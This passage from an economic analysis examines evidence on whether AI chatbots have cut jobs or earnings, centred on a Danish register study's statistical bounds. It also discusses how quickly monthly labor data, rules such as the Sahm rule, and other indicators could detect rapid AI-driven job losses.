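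| Share of workers aged 22 to 25 | Workplaces that encourage chatbots and others | Above 0.33 percentage points |
| Monthly job creation and destruction | Workplaces that encourage chatbots and others | Above 0.5% of employment |

The last bound is looser than it looks, because a workplace that lost an extra 0.5% of its jobs every month for two years, with no extra hiring, would end up about 11% smaller than it otherwise would have. The bound on total hours is much more useful.

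The earnings null also holds for people who use chatbots daily, for those who had started by late 2023, and for those who report saving more than an hour per day of use. None of the 11 occupations shows a significant effect on its own, but their confidence intervals are wide. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), could generally rule out only changes above 6% in a single occupation's earnings.

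Young workers' employment has declined in Denmark, as it has in US payroll data. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell in software development, customer support, law and marketing, among other fields. Their share of employment across the 11 occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points from October 2022 to December 2024, from about 8%. The share fell no faster at workplaces that encourage chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that firms' adoption of AI did not drive the decline.

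### Why the bound moved from 1% to 2%

The 2025 version used records up to June 2024 and ruled out earnings effects above 1%. The later version has six more months of data but a wider interval, probably because the method changed. The earlier version averaged all the months after ChatGPT's release into one estimate and compared users with every non-user. The later one estimates 2023 and 2024 separately and leaves non-users at encouraging workplaces out of the comparison group. Both changes leave less data for each estimate. The later version also has to project users' earlier earnings trend further forward.

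At the workplace level, the bound changed between the 2025 and 2026 versions mostly because they compare different gaps in chatbot use. In 2025, Humlum and Vestergaard compared workplaces that differed by 20 percentage points in the share of staff using chatbots, and they ruled out effects above 1%. The 2026 version compares workplaces that differ by about 35 points. An effect of 1% per 20 points equals 1.75% per 35 points, so the two versions rule out almost the same effect per percentage point of chatbot use.

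### What did change

Chatbots have changed what people do at work. AI led 8% of users to take on entirely new tasks when their employers had taken no initiative on it, and about 17% when their employers had. About a third of the new AI-related work consists of checking AI output or making sure AI use follows the rules. For teachers, that often means detecting homework written by AI, and 10% of teachers who have never used a chatbot at work report extra work of this kind.

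Of the users who save time, 85% spend some of it on other tasks, and fewer than 10% take longer breaks. This is a plausible reason why employers have not turned the savings into job cuts. However, only people who still had jobs could answer the survey.

Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation. By December 2024, their hours in their latest occupation had risen by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users, with the clearest increase among IT support specialists. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. These users are too few to move the average, and people who change jobs may see faster earnings growth with or without AI. Users may also have switched before they started using a chatbot, since newcomers to an occupation may find one especially helpful.

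Humlum and Vestergaard take the significant result on switching as reassurance that their design can detect effects. It does show that the data can reveal a change of 4%, but the job losses that chatbots could plausibly have caused by 2024 were much smaller.

### How large a job loss to expect

Workplaces that don't encourage chatbots still have many users, so the study compares more AI with less AI.

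| Employer's approach | Ever used chatbots at work | Use them daily | Relative loss under full conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No initiative | 41% | 7% | (baseline) |
| Encouragement only | 76% | 18% | 1.05% |
| Encouragement, company chatbot and training | 93% | 28% | 1.6% |

The last column assumes that every user saves 3.0% of their working hours, the average in the 2024 survey, and that employers turn all of that saving into job cuts. Workplaces that encourage chatbots would then lose 76% × 3.0%, or about 2.3%, of their hours, and those with no initiative would lose 41% × 3.0%, or about 1.2%. Comparing the two groups would show the difference, roughly one percentage point.

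An estimate based on frequency of use is similar. Users save about 25 minutes on each day they use a chatbot, which is 5.2% of an eight-hour day. Encouragement raises the share of daily users by about 14 points and weekly users by about 15. If a weekly user saves a fifth as much time as a daily user, the gap in saved time is about 0.9% of hours.

The true figure could be higher, because users whose employers encourage chatbots save more. Humlum and Vestergaard put average savings for users at around 2% to 4%. If encouraged users saved 4% and the others 2%, the expected gap would be 2.2%. The true figure could also be lower, because the 3.0% is a simple average of the 11 occupations, and almost half of the respondents are teachers or office clerks, who save only 0.7% and 2.2% respectively. Workers may also overstate their savings. In the 2025 version, users spent 2.2% of their hours on chatbots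 and reported saving 2.8%, or about 1.3 hours per hour of use, while American workers report saving about a third of an hour.

The 2% bound excludes only losses above roughly 1.9 times the time that the extra users saved, so it does not exclude full conversion of that time into losses, which would produce a loss of about 1%. An interval from about -2% to 2% implies a standard error of about one point. If the true loss was 1.05%, the study therefore had an 18% chance of finding a significant effect. Its minimum detectable effect was about 2.8%.

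Even 7,000 workplaces can't give much more precision, because their employment varies so much for other reasons. By December 2024, the changes that the model could not explain had a standard deviation of 56 log points. Comparing 3,000 workplaces with 4,000 others in that month alone would give a standard error of about 1.35 log points.

The Danish interval is much narrower than those from the US household survey, but the difference in AI use between the groups compared is also much smaller. The re-estimated Budget Lab comparison has a bound of about 1.1 times its full-conversion benchmark if AI time follows exposure scores, and almost five times that benchmark if AI time is as evenly spread as the occupation-group data suggest. The Danish bound lies between these two multiples and has the advantage of being based on measured use.

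Survey errors may also have made the difference in chatbot use between Danish workplaces look smaller than it is. When Humlum and Vestergaard used coworkers' reports of whether the employer encourages chatbots, encouragement raised the share of users by 73 percentage points instead of 36. An average workplace can't have a rise that large, since starting from 41% it would exceed 100%, but the estimate suggests that the real difference between workplaces is larger than individual answers imply. The study still finds no employment effect with this measure, which makes the null results somewhat more convincing.

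### What to expect for earnings

The pay comparison is between workers who use chatbots and workers who don't, so the contrast in use is as large as possible. If employers passed on all the time saved as higher pay, users' earnings would rise by about 3%. With a standard error near one percentage point, the study had about an 85% chance of detecting a rise that large, and its confidence interval excludes one.

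But pay rarely follows productivity that closely. In a Swedish study that Humlum and Vestergaard cite, workers received about 26% of their own productivity gains as pay, which would mean a 0.8% raise here. Danish workers' own estimates of the effect on their pay imply that only 3% to 7% of the savings reach their earnings, or at most 0.2% of pay. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that their tax-record estimates are too imprecise to detect pass-through of that size.

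The results for heavy users help because daily users should gain more. Developers and marketers whose employers encouraged chatbot use reported time savings of about 7%, and even in these small groups the 2025 confidence intervals excluded a pay rise that large. The earnings null is good evidence that chatbots did not raise users' pay in proportion to the time they saved. It is much weaker evidence on whether firms needed fewer people, because the researchers drew their sample in June 2024 from people then working in the 11 occupations. Someone whose job AI eliminated in 2023 would have been left out unless they had found another job in one of these occupations. The workplace comparison partly avoids this problem because the registers also cover former employees.

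### Converting the result for young workers

Meng and Chen used the bound on young workers' share of employment to calculate how much of the time saved could have become lost jobs for young people. Consider workplaces with 1,000 jobs, 80 of them held by workers aged 22 to 25. If encouragement lowered the young share by the largest amount the data allow, from 8% to 7.67%, and all 920 older workers stayed, total employment would fall to about 996.4, a loss of about 3.6 young workers.

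Encouragement adds 35 users per 100 workers, each saving 3.0% of their time. For 1,000 jobs, that is the equivalent of 10.5 full-time workers. The ratio is therefore

3.6 / 10.5 = 0.34

If the assumptions hold, at most about a third of the extra time saved became lost jobs for young workers. This upper bound is 0.36 with time savings of 2.8%, and it rises to between 0.40 and 0.43 if encouragement adds only 30 users per 100 workers.

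One assumption is that people who use chatbots only because of encouragement save as much time as the average user. If they save less, which is likely when the keenest people adopt first, the ratio is higher. The calculation also combines an estimate of time savings from one version of the study with an estimate of employment from the other.

The most restrictive assumption is that older workers keep their jobs. If a workplace cut 1% of its jobs in every age group, young workers' share of jobs would not change, and the bound would not capture the loss. The ratio therefore limits only the extra job losses among young workers, and doesn't show that two-thirds of the saved time had no effect on employment.

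That limit is also fairly loose for young workers, since 3.6 of 80 jobs is 4.5%. If the effect grows in proportion to use, going from no users to all users could have eliminated about 13% of a workplace's young workers' jobs without contradicting the data. This is close to the relative job loss in US payroll records from 2022 to 2024.

### How much of the young workers' decline could be AI

Humlum and Vestergaard set a tighter limit on how much of the national decline could come from workplaces encouraging chatbots. If the young share had fallen by the full 0.33 points at the 43% of workplaces that encourage them, the overall share would have fallen by 0.43 × 0.33, or about 0.14 points, which is less than a quarter of the 0.6-point decline.

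This calculation assumes that AI had no effect at the other 57% of workplaces, where many people also use chatbots. If the effect is instead proportional to the share of workers who have used chatbots, a 35-point difference in use accounts for at most 0.33 points of decline. The 60% of all respondents who have used them could then account for up to 0.33 × 60/35, or about 0.57 points, which is nearly the whole decline.

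The estimates are close to zero, so the most likely contribution is small, and 0.57 is the extreme that the interval allows. But the data support only the claim that the decline was not concentrated in workplaces that encourage AI, which is weaker than the claim Humlum and Vestergaard make. Chatbot use may still have contributed to the decline everywhere.

### Losses common to both groups

Like the exposure studies, the Danish comparisons miss any effect that both groups share. Humlum and Vestergaard call this the "missing intercept" and offer several reasons to think it is small. Non-users at workplaces that encouraged AI use fared no differently from non-users elsewhere, and 99.5% of non-users said AI had not affected their earnings. The 11 occupations' share of all hours worked stayed at 20%. In their model of the labor market, AI adopters affect other workers only if the adopters' own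 pay or employment changes, so a null for adopters implies little effect on anyone else.

These arguments are reasonable for pay but weaker for jobs. If the 11 occupations had lost 2% of their hours, their share of the total would have fallen only from 20% to about 19.7%, which is hard to see on a chart. The model's conclusion depends on the adopters' effects being practically zero, but the intervals allow effects of up to 2%. An employer that stops hiring because it expects AI to improve may not have adopted anything yet, and the researchers note that such anticipation would bias their estimates toward zero.

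Chatbot users' earnings were already growing slightly faster than non-users' before ChatGPT, so the 2% bound comes from a model that subtracts a separate straight-line trend for users. Subtracting this trend also removes part of any effect that builds gradually. For occupational switching, the estimate is about 4% in December 2024 without the trend and 1.3% for 2024 as a whole with it, partly for this reason. The estimate of a slow effect on earnings could shrink in the same way, so the 3% bound from the month-by-month estimates is safer to quote.

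The workplaces had followed similar paths before ChatGPT, but the estimates start only in January 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. If the firms that encouraged AI use would have grown half a point a year faster than the others even without it, that difference would completely hide full conversion. With a standard error near one point, a check on the two years before ChatGPT would usually miss a difference that small.

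### Chatbots, Denmark and two years

The study covers chatbots that workers prompt themselves (about 80% of users had used ChatGPT), but not software that handles a customer's call from start to finish. A company that had replaced its entire support team with such software before June 2024 would have had no support staff left to survey.

Denmark is probably a fair guide to other rich countries. Danish workers took up chatbots at about the same rate as Americans, and hiring and firing are comparatively easy, so employers were free to adjust. Collective agreements cover 81% of workers, which could slow changes in pay. But most of the 11 occupations negotiate pay at least partly at the firm level, and the null for earnings also holds in those occupations.

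The study's two-year period ends in December 2024, and workers have used AI more since then. Newer records would therefore allow a test for a larger effect, but only if some workplaces still use much less AI than others. If most employers come to encourage AI use, the design will lose its comparison group as the potential effect on jobs grows.

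## Detection thresholds: how soon monthly data would reveal rapid automation

The Danish study, published in March 2026, uses records that end in December 2024. A fifteen-month delay is normal for research on past events, but it would be far too long for a government that wants to know whether AI has begun to remove jobs quickly. Tests suited to retrospective studies also respond slowly to change because they average over years of data.

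A rule for detecting job effects in monthly data can raise false alarms or respond long after an effect begins. The detection delay is the time between the start of an effect and the first data release that reveals it reliably. With the same data, a more sensitive rule has a shorter delay but more false alarms.

### How long an average takes to show a rise

Suppose the unemployment gap between the most exposed workers and unexposed workers starts to widen by g percentage points a month. After n months the gap has widened by g × n, but the average over those months has risen by only g(n + 1)/2. Averaging also reduces the noise. If a single month's gap has a standard error of 1.15 points, the average of n independent months has one of 1.15/√n. The rise reaches the minimum detectable effect, with 80% power, once

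g(n + 1)/2 > 2.8 × 1.15/√n

The figure of about 1.15 is the standard error in Meng and Chen's 38-month unemployment comparison, 0.186 points, multiplied by √38. If the gap widens by 0.1 points a month, its average rise over the first 16 months is 0.85 points, just above the formula's threshold of 0.81.

The table shows the delay for three ways of averaging. The middle column averages all the months since ChatGPT's release, as a retrospective study would, even if nothing had happened in the first 38.

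| Widening per month | Average since the rise began | Average that includes 38 earlier flat months | Average of the latest three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 points | 47 months | 56 months | 94 months |
| 0.1 points | 16 months | 22 months | 20 months |
| 0.2 points | 10 months | 15 months | 11 months |
| 0.5 points | 5 months | 9 months | 5 months |
| 1 point | 3 months | 7 months | 3 months |

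Shorter averages detect fast changes sooner but take longer to detect slow ones. If the gap widens by half a point a month, the retrospective average takes nine months to detect the change, by which time the gap has widened by 4.5 points. The three-month average takes five months, by which time the gap has widened by 2.5 points. But if the gap widens by only 0.02 points a month, the three-month average takes almost eight years. The first column does well throughout because it assumes that the researcher knows when the rise began, which nobody does at the time.

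These delays also assume that the researcher knows the earlier gap exactly and that each month's error is independent of the others. The second assumption is false for the CPS, which interviews a household for four months in a row, leaves it out for eight and then interviews it for four more. About three-quarters of one month's households were therefore also in the sample the month before. If the March sample happens to include too many unemployed programmers, most of them will still be in the sample in April, so a year of interviews contains less information than twelve independent samples would. If the overlap halved the information, the delays in the first column would grow from 47 to 59 months at 0.02 points a month, from 16 to 20 at 0.1, and from 5 to 7 at 0.5.

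However, 1.15 points is probably too high for the noise in a single month. The 0.186 already reflects errors that carry over from month to month, including shocks to whole occupations that last for years, and scaling it up treats all of these errors as independent each month. As a rough check, the American Economic Association's *A Cut in the CPS Sample Size Would Put Reliable Measurement* (2024) gives the survey's design standard as a margin of error of 0.2 points, at 90% confidence, for monthly changes in the national unemployment rate. That implies a standard error of about 0.12 points. The standard error would be about twice that for a group a quarter as large, and about 0.35 points for the gap between two such groups.

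With noise of 0.35 points, detection would take 21 months for a rise of 0.02 points a month, 7 months for 0.1 and 2 months for 0.5. These figures are too optimistic because they ignore shocks to occupations. For a fast rise, the real delay should lie between these figures and the longer set. For a slow rise, even the longer delays may be too short, because more months of data don't help separate AI's effect from another trend that lasts as long.

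### Testing every month

Researchers who track AI's effects usually repeat their tests when new data arrive, and each test is another chance of a false alarm. Twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46). Over three years the chance is 84%. If each test covers all the data so far, the results are correlated, and the chance over twelve tests falls only to about 20%.

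Medical researchers face the same problem when they check a drug trial several times before it ends. They use sequential boundaries, which are stricter thresholds that keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. With twelve checks, Pocock's version requires an estimate about 2.6 standard errors from zero at every check, instead of the usual 1.96. O'Brien and Fleming's version requires more than 7 at the first check and relaxes to about 2.1 at the last.

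The O'Brien–Fleming version suits drug trials, because doctors do not want to stop a trial early on weak evidence. It is a poor choice for a warning system, where an early signal is most valuable. In the example, Pocock's threshold would lengthen the delay only from 16 months to 18 when the gap widens by 0.1 points a month, and from 5 months to 6 when it widens by half a point.

Both versions need a planned number of checks, and monthly monitoring of AI has no planned end. Factories have long had a method for this case, the cumulative-sum chart. Each month, the researcher measures how many standard errors the gap is above its baseline, subtracts a small allowance k, and adds the result to a running total. The total never goes below zero:

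new total = max(0, old total + reading − k)

Each month, the running total changes by that month's reading minus k, but it never drops below zero. The alarm sounds when the total passes a threshold h. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, readings of 0.2, 1.4, 0.9, 1.8, 1.2 and 1.6 give totals of 0, 0.9, 1.3, 2.6, 3.3 and 4.4, so the alarm sounds in the sixth month, although no single reading is statistically significant. Because the total never drops below zero, three flat years after ChatGPT's release would not slow the response to a later change.

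Raising the threshold h reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay. A standard approximation gives these averages, assuming that errors are independent from month to month. The delay is the time to detect a lasting jump of one monthly standard error.

| Threshold h | Time between false alarms | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 months | 4.4 months |
| 3 | 10 years | 6.4 months |
| 4 | 28 years | 8.3 months |
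| 5 | 78 years | 10.3 months |

Each step up in the threshold delays detection by two months and makes false alarms about a third as frequent. One false alarm every ten years seems tolerable if the signal leads only to a closer look at the data.

### The Sahm rule

The best-known rule for monthly labor data is much simpler. The economist Claudia Sahm devised it in 2019 to trigger fiscal stimulus automatically. It averages the national unemployment rate over three months and compares the result with the lowest such average in the previous twelve months. A rise of 0.5 percentage points or more signals a recession.

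The Sahm rule has a good record. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024), it triggered by the fourth month of all nine recessions since 1960. In two cases it triggered before the recession began, and in 1976 it triggered without a recession. Michaillat (2025), in *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests*, reports an average delay of 2.7 months and a maximum of seven. The committee that officially dates US recessions has taken 6.3 months on average to announce one, and took eleven months to announce the Great Recession.

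In August 2024 the Sahm rule triggered again, when the July jobs report put the rise at 0.53 points. Sahm said she was not concerned that the country was in a recession (Daniel, 2024, *This recession indicator is flashing red*). People who start looking for work also raise the unemployment rate, as Vanek Smith (2024) explains in *How reliable is the Sahm rule as a recession indicator?* According to the Congressional Research Service, about a third of the past year's increase in unemployment came from people entering or re-entering the labor force. Layoffs were still below their pre-pandemic level, and no recession followed.

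Michaillat and Saez (2024), in *Has the Recession Started?*, reduce false alarms by calculating one indicator from unemployment and another from job vacancies. They use whichever shows the smaller deterioration, so a blip in only one series has no effect. This rule detects recessions with an average delay of 1.2 months and a maximum of three. They also replace the single threshold with a range from 0.3 to 0.8 points, over which the estimated probability of a recession rises from 0 to 100%. Employ America, a policy group that favored interest-rate cuts in 2024, similarly objected to the Sahm rule, arguing that a reading just below 0.5 is not safe.

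Michaillat then had an algorithm search 95,832 indicators built from the same two series. Only 1,028 identified every recession since 1929 without a false alarm. When he tested ways of choosing among such indicators on held-out episodes, picking those with the earliest first warnings worked worst. In a simulation of the decades since 1978, his algorithm still falsely signaled a recession during the 2023–24 slowdown. Designing an alarm for AI job losses is harder because there is no past wave of them on which to test it.

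The Sahm rule also misses slow change. It compares unemployment only with the previous twelve months, so a steady rise of less than about 0.042 percentage points a month (0.5/12) never triggers it, even if unemployment climbs by almost five points over ten years.

The rule also cannot identify a cause. If unemployment rises about equally among the most and least exposed workers, as it has since 2022 in SIEPR's figures, a national rule detects the rise if it is fast enough, whether AI or interest rates caused it, but the gap comparison misses it because the gap barely changes. The vacancy check could also hide AI job losses. If AI removed office jobs during a boom, vacancies elsewhere might stay high, and the rise in unemployment would not trigger a rule that requires both series to worsen.

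### Forecasts as monthly rises

How much these delays matter depends on how fast AI might remove jobs. In May 2025 Amodei told Axios, in *Behind the Curtain* (2025), that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Unemployment was then about 4.2%, so his forecast implied a rise of between 0.1 points a month (10% after five years) and 1.3 points a month (20% after one). The one-year version did not happen, since the rate was again 4.2% in June 2026, as Lichtenberg reported in Fortune. The forecast would still be correct if unemployment rose to 10–20% by May 2030.

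Korinek and colleagues describe three scenarios for the start of 2030 and attach no probabilities to them. Without AI, unemployment in their model would be 3.8%. It reaches 3.9% in the modest scenario, 4.6% in the substantial one and 11.9% in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, 17.9% of cognitive workers (those in managerial, professional, sales and office jobs) are unemployed. The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027.

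*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists along with AI experts and forecasters. The economists put a 14% chance on "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even in that case, the median economist expects unemployment of about 6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary.

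The next table assumes a steady rise, beginning in June 2026 for Amodei and the economists and at the start of 2028 for the scenarios. It ignores noise.

| Forecast | Unemployment | Rise per month | Sahm rule triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, lower end | 10% by May 2030 | 0.12 points | After 6 months |
| Amodei, upper end | 20% by May 2030 | 0.34 points | After 3 months |
| Extreme scenario | 11.9% by 2030 | 0.34 points | After 3 months |
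| Substantial scenario | 4.6% by 2030 | 0.03 points | Never |
| Economists, rapid progress | 6% by 2030 | 0.03 to 0.04 points | Never, or after about a year |

If Amodei is right and unemployment rises steadily, the rise will be detectable without a sophisticated test. The gap in unemployment between exposed and unexposed workers would also reveal it within about half a year if the extra unemployment fell mostly on the exposed quarter of workers, because their rate would rise about four times as fast as the national rate. The effects predicted by the smaller forecasts would be much harder to detect, although the substantial scenario cuts cognitive employment by 3.9%.

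In the economists' rapid scenario, the share of adults who work or look for work falls from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030, a larger change than the one in unemployment. A detection rule based only on unemployment would miss that fall.

A steady rise is also the easiest to detect. Lichtenberg argues that at the pace Amodei described, unemployment data should already show some divergence between exposed and other workers. McCrory finds none and does not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. That is good evidence against a steady rise to 10% but weak evidence against an accelerating one. Suppose unemployment due to AI doubles every six months and adds 5.8 points by May 2030. In June 2026 it would have been 0.03 points, which no survey could detect, and it would not pass half a point until about August 2028. After that, job losses would double for every six months that detection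 was delayed.

Employers may also respond to AI by freezing hiring before they lay anyone off. Chen (2026) expects this in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, a stress test of rapid AI adoption, and considers hiring freezes the hardest response to see in real time because there is no event to record. His model also includes a feedback loop in which displaced workers spend less, firms' margins shrink, and firms adopt AI faster to cut costs. He gives no probability for such a spiral. If it is possible, though, delay does harm beyond the jobs lost while people wait for data.

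### When the employer survey could detect full conversion

The annual employer survey is more precise than the monthly household survey, so it would probably reveal full conversion first. Meng and Chen plot the smallest effect that the employer survey could detect with 80% power at successive survey dates. They hold the mix of occupations and the spread of exposure scores fixed, treat AI hours as known, and freeze or interpolate the standard errors. They warn that the projection doesn't establish when the data will be conclusive.

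Readers can approximate the projection from figures already given. Each May estimate reflects average AI hours over the previous two and a half years of survey rounds. Under full conversion, an occupation loses about 0.47% of its jobs per standard deviation of AI use for each percentage point of AI hours. The table assumes that AI hours keep growing by about 0.7 points every half-year, as they have since late 2024. In the last column, the standard error grows with the square root of the time since May 2022, because unrelated shocks to occupations accumulate.

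| Survey estimates | Average AI hours | Loss under full conversion | Chance of detection, same standard error | Chance of detection, growing standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 2.5% | 1.2% | 35% | 35% |
| May 2026 | 4.5% | 2.1% | 79% | 67% |
| May 2027 | 6.0% | 2.8% | 96% | 81% |

On these assumptions, the May 2027 estimates would be the first with a good chance of detecting full conversion either way, and they will probably come out in 2028. By then the actual loss would be well above 2.8%, because AI hours in the latest round would be almost 8%.

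These chances of detection assume that AI time follows the exposure scores. If AI time is instead spread as evenly as the survey of work hours suggests, the expected loss in May 2027 falls to about 0.6%, and the chance of detecting it falls to about 10%. The drift that this survey showed before AI would also remain. A null result in 2028 could therefore still come from a study with little chance of detecting an effect.

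### How strong a signal to wait for

The usual 5% significance threshold is meant mainly to prevent false alarms. For job losses, a late response may be worse than a false alarm. Korinek and colleagues cite evidence that displaced workers earn 10% to 20% less even after finding new jobs, with the losses concentrated among those who change occupation.

Decision theory gives a simple rule for when to act. Let F be the cost of acting needlessly and W the cost of wrongly waiting. Acting is better once the probability that large losses are under way exceeds

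F/(F + W)

If waiting would do nine times as much harm as acting needlessly, the threshold is 10%, and if acting needlessly would do four times as much harm as waiting, it is 80%. The same data can therefore justify some measures and not others. The table uses invented figures for these harms and assumes an official who initially sees a 10% chance that large losses have begun. The last column shows how many times more likely the data must be if large losses have begun than if they have not, in order to reach the threshold.

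| Measure | F to W | Probability needed | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better data, emergency benefits drafted in advance | 1 to 9 | 10% | None beyond the starting belief |
| Longer unemployment benefits, retraining | 1 to 1 | 50% | 9 to 1 |
| Limits on how fast firms deploy AI | 4 to 1 | 80% | 36 to 1 |

A barely significant result favors an effect over no effect by at most about 7 to 1, slightly less than the second measure requires. A second month of similar data would probably be enough. The third measure requires much stronger evidence, partly because restrictions on a useful technology have large downsides and may be hard to reverse.

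If the threshold is so low that officials act on every weak signal, they will spend money on problems that do not exist, and people will stop believing the warnings. The threshold should also be higher if the response would do little good even when the alarm is correct.

Anthropic (2026) proposes a tiered plan in its economic policy framework, with the unemployment rate as the main trigger. The first tier assumes a rate of about 5% and the second about 10%. The company wants savings accounts for workers to start before any disruption is visible, because they take years to grow. It also notes that the existing triggers for extended unemployment benefits can activate late.

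The framework's second tier could also come late. On the steady path to 10% in May 2030, unemployment would reach that tier more than three years after the Sahm rule triggered. A recession not caused by AI could reach it too, as the Great Recession did. A rule that combined the size and speed of the rise in unemployment with the gap between exposed and other workers would give an earlier warning and a better idea of the cause. The framework does recommend watching participation, wages and labor's share of income alongside unemployment.

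### Why a null from the chatbot years may not hold later

Nearly all the null results so far come from a period when workers mostly used AI by typing requests into a chatbot and checking the answers. Both the amount people use AI and the number of jobs each hour of use removes can change after such a study.

The same evidence allows for larger job losses as AI use grows. With AI hours at about 6%, the re-estimated Budget Lab comparison allows a relative loss of up to 5% in exposed occupations. If AI hours doubled and employers responded to each hour as before, that limit would rise to nearly 10%. At the growth rate since late 2024, hours would double by about mid-2028. The 5% limit would still be correct for early 2026, but it would be wrong to cite it in 2028 as a limit on losses at that time.

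More capable systems could also change how many jobs are lost per hour of AI use. A chatbot saves a worker a fraction of the time they spend using it. An AI agent, which carries out a long task without supervision, may do a day's work after a few minutes of instruction. The survey of AI hours would count only those minutes, so the relation between AI hours and lost jobs estimated from chatbots would no longer apply. Korinek and colleagues report that about half of the use on Claude's consumer site looks like automation, where the user delegates the task, and about three-quarters of the use through the interface that businesses build on. They assume 90% in their extreme scenario.

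Jobs may also survive until AI can do the last of their tasks. McCrory points out that Claude does not yet handle all the tasks of any occupation in the Labor Department's database. If AI can do nine of an insurance clerk's ten tasks, the employer still needs someone for the tenth, and may use the saved time to process more claims. Amodei likewise said in May 2026 that people whose jobs are 90% automated will spend their time on the remaining 10%. But once AI can do the tenth task, the employer may not need a clerk. A null result from the years when AI did five or nine of the tasks would be poor evidence about what happens when it can do all ten.

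Some lessons from the chatbot years should still apply to later AI systems. Firms took time to reorganize work, workers found other uses for the hours they saved, and cheaper services may have attracted more customers. None of this depends on a particular AI system. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they differ on what highly capable AI would do to it, and less because they differ on how fast AI will improve. Evidence about how employers respond is therefore relevant to the main dispute, and a null result is a reason to expect somewhat smaller effects from later systems too. How much smaller depends on whether employers kept their staff because adjustment is slow or because AI could not yet replace them, and the employment data can't distinguish these explanations.

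Meng and Chen's CPS comparison showed no significant relative loss for young workers up to June 2025 but, on one exposure measure, a significant loss over the following fifteen months. AI may not be the whole cause, but anyone who had relied on the earlier null result to plan for 2026 would have been using out-of-date evidence within a year.

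## Indicators that could give earlier warning

Before AI raises unemployment, workers have to start using it and employers have to find that they need fewer people. Figures on AI use or hiring could therefore give earlier warning than the unemployment rate, but a change in them is weaker evidence that AI is reducing employment.

### What each indicator would pick up

| Indicator | What it would pick up | How soon figures appear | Common cause of a misleading signal |
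|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys of AI use | Adoption | Every two weeks for US firms, quarterly for workers' AI hours | New question wording, vague answers |
| AI companies' usage logs | Tasks people bring to AI | When the company chooses | One product's users are not typical |
| Online job postings | Plans to hire | Daily | Jobs that nobody intends to fill |
| Private payroll records | Hires and departures | Monthly | The payroll company's clients are not typical |
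| Government wage records | The same, for most jobs | Four to nine months later | No occupations, so only industries can be compared |
| Layoff notices | Planned mass layoffs | Before the layoff | Employers choose which reason to give |
| Unemployment claims | Layoffs | Weekly | Many people never claim |
| Unemployment rate | People without work who are looking for it | Monthly | Small samples, new job seekers |

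Measures of AI use give the earliest warning, but they are hard to compare. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag) collects estimates of the share of businesses using AI in 2025 that range from 9% to 78%. In November 2025, the US Census Bureau changed its question to firms from whether they used AI to produce goods and services to whether they used it in any business function. The reported share rose from 10% to 17%, so the new wording would have triggered a warning set at 15%.

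Researchers can also ask employers what they expect. Goldschlag cites a survey of about 6,000 executives in four countries, in which about 90% of firms reported no effect of AI on employment or productivity over the past three years, but only about 40% expected none over the next three. These expectations could be an early warning, or executives could be repeating what they read.

*What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Beech, 2026) describes a national database of online job postings that updates daily. It also cites an analysis that classed 18% to 22% of online listings in 2024 as "ghost jobs" that employers never meant to fill. A constant share of ghost jobs would not distort a trend, but the share may change just when companies become unsure how many people they need. Postings also react to interest rates, as they seem to have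 done in spring 2022.

Layoff notices come closest to showing why jobs were cut. US law requires larger employers to give warning of mass layoffs, but Beech points out that the notices go to state and local governments rather than the federal government. They don't cover small employers, remote workers or contractors. A company's stated reason is also weak evidence, since it may blame AI to please investors or avoid mentioning it to please staff. Goldschlag thinks it is worth asking employers how many layoffs are due to AI, but expects the answers to become less reliable as firms reorganize around it and can no longer separate its effect from those of other changes.

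### Why hiring usually falls before layoffs rise

A company that hires nobody while 2% of its staff leave each month shrinks by about a fifth in a year without laying anyone off. Layoffs would appear in unemployment claims only if AI removed work faster than that, or if the company didn't want to wait for staff to leave. Flat claims are therefore good evidence against a sudden loss of jobs but poor evidence against a slow one.

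The payroll data fit this order, since the gap for young workers came from hiring, not departures. Other work is consistent with it. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment falls sharply at firms that adopt AI, relative to firms that don't, while senior employment barely changes.

A fall in hiring can also be a false signal, though. Lambert and Schindler found that junior hiring had declined in AI-exposed jobs, but that exposure to remote work could explain the decline. The Danish register study also found no link between whether a workplace encouraged chatbot use and how many young people it employed. The evidence supports the idea that shrinking firms cut hiring before they lay people off, but it is less clear that AI has caused firms to start doing so.

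### Why losses enter the records before new jobs

Even a correct warning of job losses can give the wrong picture of total employment, because payroll records pick up lost jobs sooner than new ones. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, built a model of this delay. It works roughly as follows:

1. AI cuts the hours needed to make existing products, and firms can use it there at once because they already have customers and staff.
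2. Those firms could sell more at the lower cost, but finding customers and expanding takes years.
3. AI also makes it cheaper to start new products, but a new product needs development before it needs employees. Founders do much of that work unpaid.

If AI suddenly became 50% more efficient in this model, paid hours would fall by 4.6% immediately and recover after about three years. If the same gain were spread over seven years, which is closer to how adoption has gone, paid hours would fall by at most 0.23%, nearly four years in, and recover by about year seven.

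Slow recording makes the dip look worse. Suppose work in new activities takes one to three years on average to reach the payroll statistics, because it starts as founders' or contractors' time. The dip of 0.23% would appear in the data as 0.6% to 1.0%, and the apparent recovery would come in year 8 to 12. A warning system based on payrolls would overstate the net loss about three- or fourfold. This error matters more for forecasts of total employment than for decisions about retraining, because the displaced workers would still have lost their jobs.

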